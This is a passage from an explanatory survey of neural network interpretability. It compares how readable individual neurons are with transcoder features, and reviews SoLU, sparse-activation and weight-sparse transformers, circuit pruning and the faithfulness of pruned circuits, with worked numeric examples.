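Neurons also become harder to understand below their highest activations. In the researchers' sorting test, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then had to match a new passage to the right unit. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when all the passages came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. The researchers ran no systematic test with people, so the scores show that a model can tell the passages apart, not that a person could explain them.

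Transcoders sometimes also give more complete attribution graphs, which trace how units affect one another and the output. The replacement score measures how much of the graph's influence passes through the labelled units instead of through what they leave out. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the strongest neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. The lower KL divergence of corrected neurons therefore doesn't mean they are better for tracing every step.

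An example with the word "red" shows what a transcoder can add. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active.

| Neuron | Main responses | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 7405 | Words for various colours | 8.0 |
| 5039 | "Red" and "transparent", among others | 5.3 |
| 10102 | "Red", "ted" and "teddy" | 1.4 |

None of the three neurons means "red" by itself. One TopK transcoder had features whose strongest responses were only to "red". Combining four neurons largely reproduced the output direction of one of these features, with a similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The label "red" is shorter and more accurate than the neurons' separate labels.

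But the Gemma Scope transcoder did not learn the same solution. The features it used on this prompt corresponded to the individual neurons, and one still mixed "red" with "transparent". Learning a dictionary therefore doesn't guarantee clearer units, even when clearer ones are possible.

### How the findings of 2024 and 2026 fit together

Templeton and colleagues seem to have found that features have little to do with neurons, while Shabalin and Piotrowski seem to have found that many features are close to being neurons. Part of the difference comes from how they count. Suppose a dictionary has 100 features that match neurons, each active on 5% of tokens, and 900 features that don't, each active on 0.5%. On an average token, 5 of the matching features and 4.5 of the others are active. So 90% of the features have no matching neuron, but the remaining 10% account for 53% of the activations.

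The two studies' figures are compatible because a small share of features can supply most of the activations. Templeton and colleagues counted every sampled feature equally and found no strongly correlated neuron for 82% of them. In the later half of Gemma 3 4B, 7% of transcoder features are neuron features, but they supply over half of the activations. An explanation that uses only the features active on one prompt will therefore contain a far larger share of neuron features than a random sample from the dictionary.

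Correlation can also miss a match that a threshold would reveal. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on one token in 1,000 and 0 on the rest. A neuron has an activation of 10 on the same tokens, and either 1 or −1, equally often, on all the others. The neuron predicts the feature perfectly if activations below 5 are ignored, but its many weak activations reduce the correlation to 0.30.

This is unlikely to explain the whole result for Claude 3 Sonnet, because researchers inspected the best-matching neurons and found that they also differed from the features in meaning. However, the researchers chose those neurons by correlation, so they may have missed better matches of this kind.

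The difference in activation range also helps explain why neurons seemed so unclear in 2024 and much clearer in 2026. The neurons that Templeton and colleagues examined typically responded to several unrelated contexts. Shabalin and Piotrowski found much the same when they included weaker activations, and neurons were competitive with learned features only when they looked at the strongest activations. They say their results explain the gap in interpretability scores but do not close it.

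The studies also examine different layers and models. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet describe the residual stream, where a feature can combine the effects of many layers, while a transcoder describes one MLP block. Bricken and colleagues' small model has only one MLP block, so it has none of the late layers where neurons do best. Nobody has shown that the share of neuron features in Claude 3 Sonnet's MLP blocks is similar to that in Gemma or Llama.

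There is good evidence that learned features do better than neurons on word combinations in early layers, where transcoder features represent phrases that single neurons do not. In late layers, the learned features that are active most often tend to resemble neurons, and their advantage depends on whether the explanation has to cover weak activations as well as strong ones. In a fair test of late layers, people would label both kinds of unit over their whole activation range, with the same number active on each token and the same chance to correct their outputs.

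## Networks trained to have readable neurons

The networks described so far were trained only to do their tasks well, and that training does not reward neurons for having a single meaning. This alone may explain why their neurons are hard to interpret. To test whether the difficulty is inherent to neurons, researchers have changed the design or training of networks to favour neurons that people can understand.

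### An activation function that favours single neurons

An early attempt came shortly before the toy models of superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the nonlinearity in a transformer's MLP blocks with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax turns the layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives larger values much larger shares. SoLU then multiplies each value by its share. Each output depends on every value in the layer, so SoLU is not an elementwise nonlinearity. Here, "neuron" means one coordinate of SoLU's output.

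| Values before SoLU | Values after SoLU |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

A feature carried by one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. During training, this favours putting each feature on its own neuron.

To test the result, some of the researchers judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five model sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading texts that strongly activated it, and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons were interpretable with SoLU and about 35% without. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion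 parameters, the shares were 42% and 33%. This difference of about five neurons in 60 could easily be chance.

### How normalisation let features stay hidden

Models with SoLU alone performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. When the researchers added LayerNorm, a step that subtracts the layer's mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation, the SoLU models performed about as well as ordinary ones of the same size.

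LayerNorm also undoes much of the suppression. Suppose a feature is spread over four neurons with the values 1, −1, 1 and −1. SoLU shrinks these to 0.44, −0.06, 0.44 and −0.06, so someone looking at the neurons would see only weak activations. LayerNorm turns them back into exactly 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the rest of the network receives the feature at full strength.

There is some evidence that the trained models did this. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to have nothing to do with either word. This was an informal check of one neuron by someone who knew the hypothesis, but the result fits the loss of performance without LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU had made some features easier to read and others harder to find.

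They later lost confidence in their test as well, because it looked only at strong activations, which SoLU specifically encourages to have one meaning.

### Allowing only a few neurons to be active

A stricter design sets weak activations to exactly zero, so that no feature can be encoded in them. *Sparse Transformer* does this in a five-layer model trained on short children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight highest activations on each token.

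GPT-4o-mini labelled 100 randomly chosen neurons based on their strongest activations, then used each label to predict which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Eight active neurons per token | 8,192 | 86.6% |
| Ordinary, same number of neurons | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Ordinary, same performance | 1,024 | 60.5% |

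The extra neurons alone account for little of the improvement. However, the sparse model needs eight times as many neurons as an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Only eight neurons are active at once, but the model still has to compute all 8,192 incoming sums to determine which ones.

The circuit for the hungry boy contains 11 neurons, including one that responds to a character's hunger and others that promote "eat". The model gives "eat" 95% of its usual probability with only these neurons intact, and 20% without them. For 14 of the 15 other examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached the same 95%, and the median circuit had 12. The attention blocks kept running in these tests, as they did in Arora and colleagues' tests.

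The researchers also trained an ordinary, denser MLP block to imitate a sparse one. Each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, so roughly the same computation can be readable in one set of neurons and unreadable in another.

### Removing most of the connections

A circuit made of readable neurons is still hard to read if each neuron is connected to thousands of others. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to link the neurons a model uses to make a simple choice of verb. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by researchers at OpenAI, reduces the number of connections by keeping most of a model's weights at zero.

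Training starts with an ordinary transformer. After every step, the software keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It lowers the number of weights it keeps over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 survives. A feature spread over 20 neurons needs at least 20 nonzero weights to reach the next layer, while a feature on one neuron may need only one, so limiting the number of nonzero weights discourages the model from spreading features over many neurons.

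Limiting the number of nonzero weights also gives meaning to the coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis in an ordinary model. Rotating these coordinates in a sparse model would generally make some zero weights nonzero and exceed the limit.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two.

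To find the circuit for a task, the researchers gave every neuron, attention channel and connection point to the residual stream an on/off switch. These components are the circuit's nodes, and the nonzero weights between them are its edges. A switched-off node is fixed at its average value over the training data. A second round of training adjusted only the switches, penalizing wrong answers and each node left on. The target was an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

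At equal task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with similar overall performance. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full sparse model severely damaged its performance on that circuit's task.

### Two neurons that close a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and two of the nodes are neurons in the first MLP block. Neuron 985 is positive on an opening quotation mark, single or double. Neuron 460 is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.

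An attention head in a later layer combines the two neurons' signals. Neuron 985's signal determines which positions the head attends to, and neuron 460's signal is the information it copies. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the program so far is `print("hello`, and the head multiplies neuron 985's signal by 5 before applying a softmax.

| Token | Neuron 985 | Neuron 460 | Share of attention |
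|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| (" | 1 | 1 | 98.7% |
| hello | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |

The head outputs 0.987, the attention-weighted average of the values in neuron 460's column. A positive output favours a closing double quotation mark. If the string had opened with a single mark, neuron 460 would be −1 at that mark, the output would be −0.987, and the model would predict a closing single mark.

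This explanation is more complete than Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits, because the test also ablated every attention channel outside the circuit. The test left on one dense part of the model, a table that predicts the next token from the current one, but its predictions do not depend on which mark opened the string.

The circuit's four main parts, two neurons and two attention channels, have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine used here. However, not every node has a single meaning across all the training data.

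### Explanations that predict new mistakes

In the circuit for brackets, one attention channel detects opening brackets, and a head averages that channel over the text so far to estimate how deeply the list is nested. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give the same average as one in 20, which suggests that the circuit will underestimate the depth of long lists. As predicted, the full model often failed to close long nested lists correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability also showed this failure. An unmatched bracket in a comment could also make the full model close a simple list with two brackets.

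The explanation predicted mistakes in the full model on inputs outside the original task, which is strong evidence for it. But the circuit's main parts are attention and residual channels. The researchers simplified the circuit by hand, leaving out 48 MLP neurons and 11 attention channels that they considered redundant. Of the three circuits they studied in detail, only the one for quotation marks depends mainly on labelled neurons.

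Some nodes also need more explanation than a name. The node for nesting depth takes different values outside a list, inside a simple list and inside a nested one, so a reader has to know what each value means. On more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

### Small circuits that the model does not use

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main comparison on three English tasks. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than ordinary models did, but pruning could find circuits that misrepresented the model.

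In one test, Drori pruned a model to follow a nonsense rule, continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for the sensible task of choosing between "he" and "she". Pruning can therefore build a behaviour from a model's parts even if the whole model never shows it.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". In the sentences used for pruning, one name was always male and the other female. A circuit could therefore succeed by predicting the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's, a shortcut that fails if both names are male. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability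 near zero, so they cannot have captured how the model did the task.

Normalisation again caused part of the problem. Removing nodes reduces the total activity, and the final normalisation step scales up what remains, so a few nodes can seem sufficient even when the full model relies on many. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

These results are a serious reason for caution about using circuit size as a measure, but they don't refute the explanation of how the OpenAI model closes strings. Drori mostly used zero ablation and acknowledges that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though these would have had around 100 nodes for a simple pronoun task. The OpenAI researchers used mean ablation and checked their descriptions of individual nodes by changing the nodes' activations.

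### Reading single weights

Researchers can avoid pruning by studying each connection across ordinary text, without choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

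To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the rule applied. A rule passed only if it applied to no more than half of the text and this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance. Restoring the weight everywhere else instead had to recover at most 25%. The rule also had to work reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
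|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, short stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, short stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, general text (Pythia-70M) | 0.4% |

In the Python model, one neuron responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases, so the weights show how these specific cases combine into the broader response to numbers that the neuron's label describes.

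Still, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the rules couldn't describe, because the rules were short computer programs that mostly checked nearby words. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that knowing when a weight matters is not enough to know what it computes.

### What readable connections cost

If the number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model improves this trade-off. In the OpenAI experiments, widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. Widening a model this way leaves each neuron with fewer nonzero weights on average. A million nonzero weights average 1,000 per neuron in a model with 1,000 neurons, but only ten per neuron in a model with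 100,000.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Current chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights don't form. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks, compared with about 60 trillion for other calculations. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers argue that sparse models can never match the efficiency of ordinary ones.

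They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as an unsolved problem. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model by current standards, has eight billion parameters.

### Linking a sparse model to an ordinary one

Developers are unlikely to train a leading model this way, so the OpenAI researchers tried using a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate one model's activity into the other's before every attention and MLP block. They trained the sparse model and bridges to match the ordinary model's predictions even when the computation switched from one model to the other partway through.

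The researchers then changed individual labelled channels in the sparse model and translated each change into the ordinary model. Changing the channel for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. Changing a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

These two hand-picked examples from four-layer models show that a readable unit in one model can correspond to a direction that matters in an ordinary model. That direction involves many coordinates, so the method does not make the ordinary model's own neurons readable.

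### Whether the impossibility claim survives

The circuit for closing strings is a counterexample to the most general form of the impossibility claim. Two neurons with short, accurate labels, together with a simple rule for how attention combines them, account for nearly all of one behaviour. The limit therefore does not come from neurons as such. But the behaviour is a choice between two quotation marks in a small model built to be readable, so the claim could still be true of ordinary language models and of more complicated behaviour.

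Making every neuron readable would not guarantee a complete explanation of the network either. Elhage and colleagues note that a model like GPT-3 has millions of neurons, and that labelling each one would not give an overall picture of the model. The OpenAI researchers add that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, no training method could make a short explanation complete.

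Nobody has measured how much extra computation small, readable circuits require in models as large as those people use. The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times the computation comes from much smaller models, and that multiple could rise or fall with size. SoLU is the only one of these methods that researchers have tested on a model with tens of billions of parameters. It reduced performance there by almost nothing, but it made few additional neurons readable.
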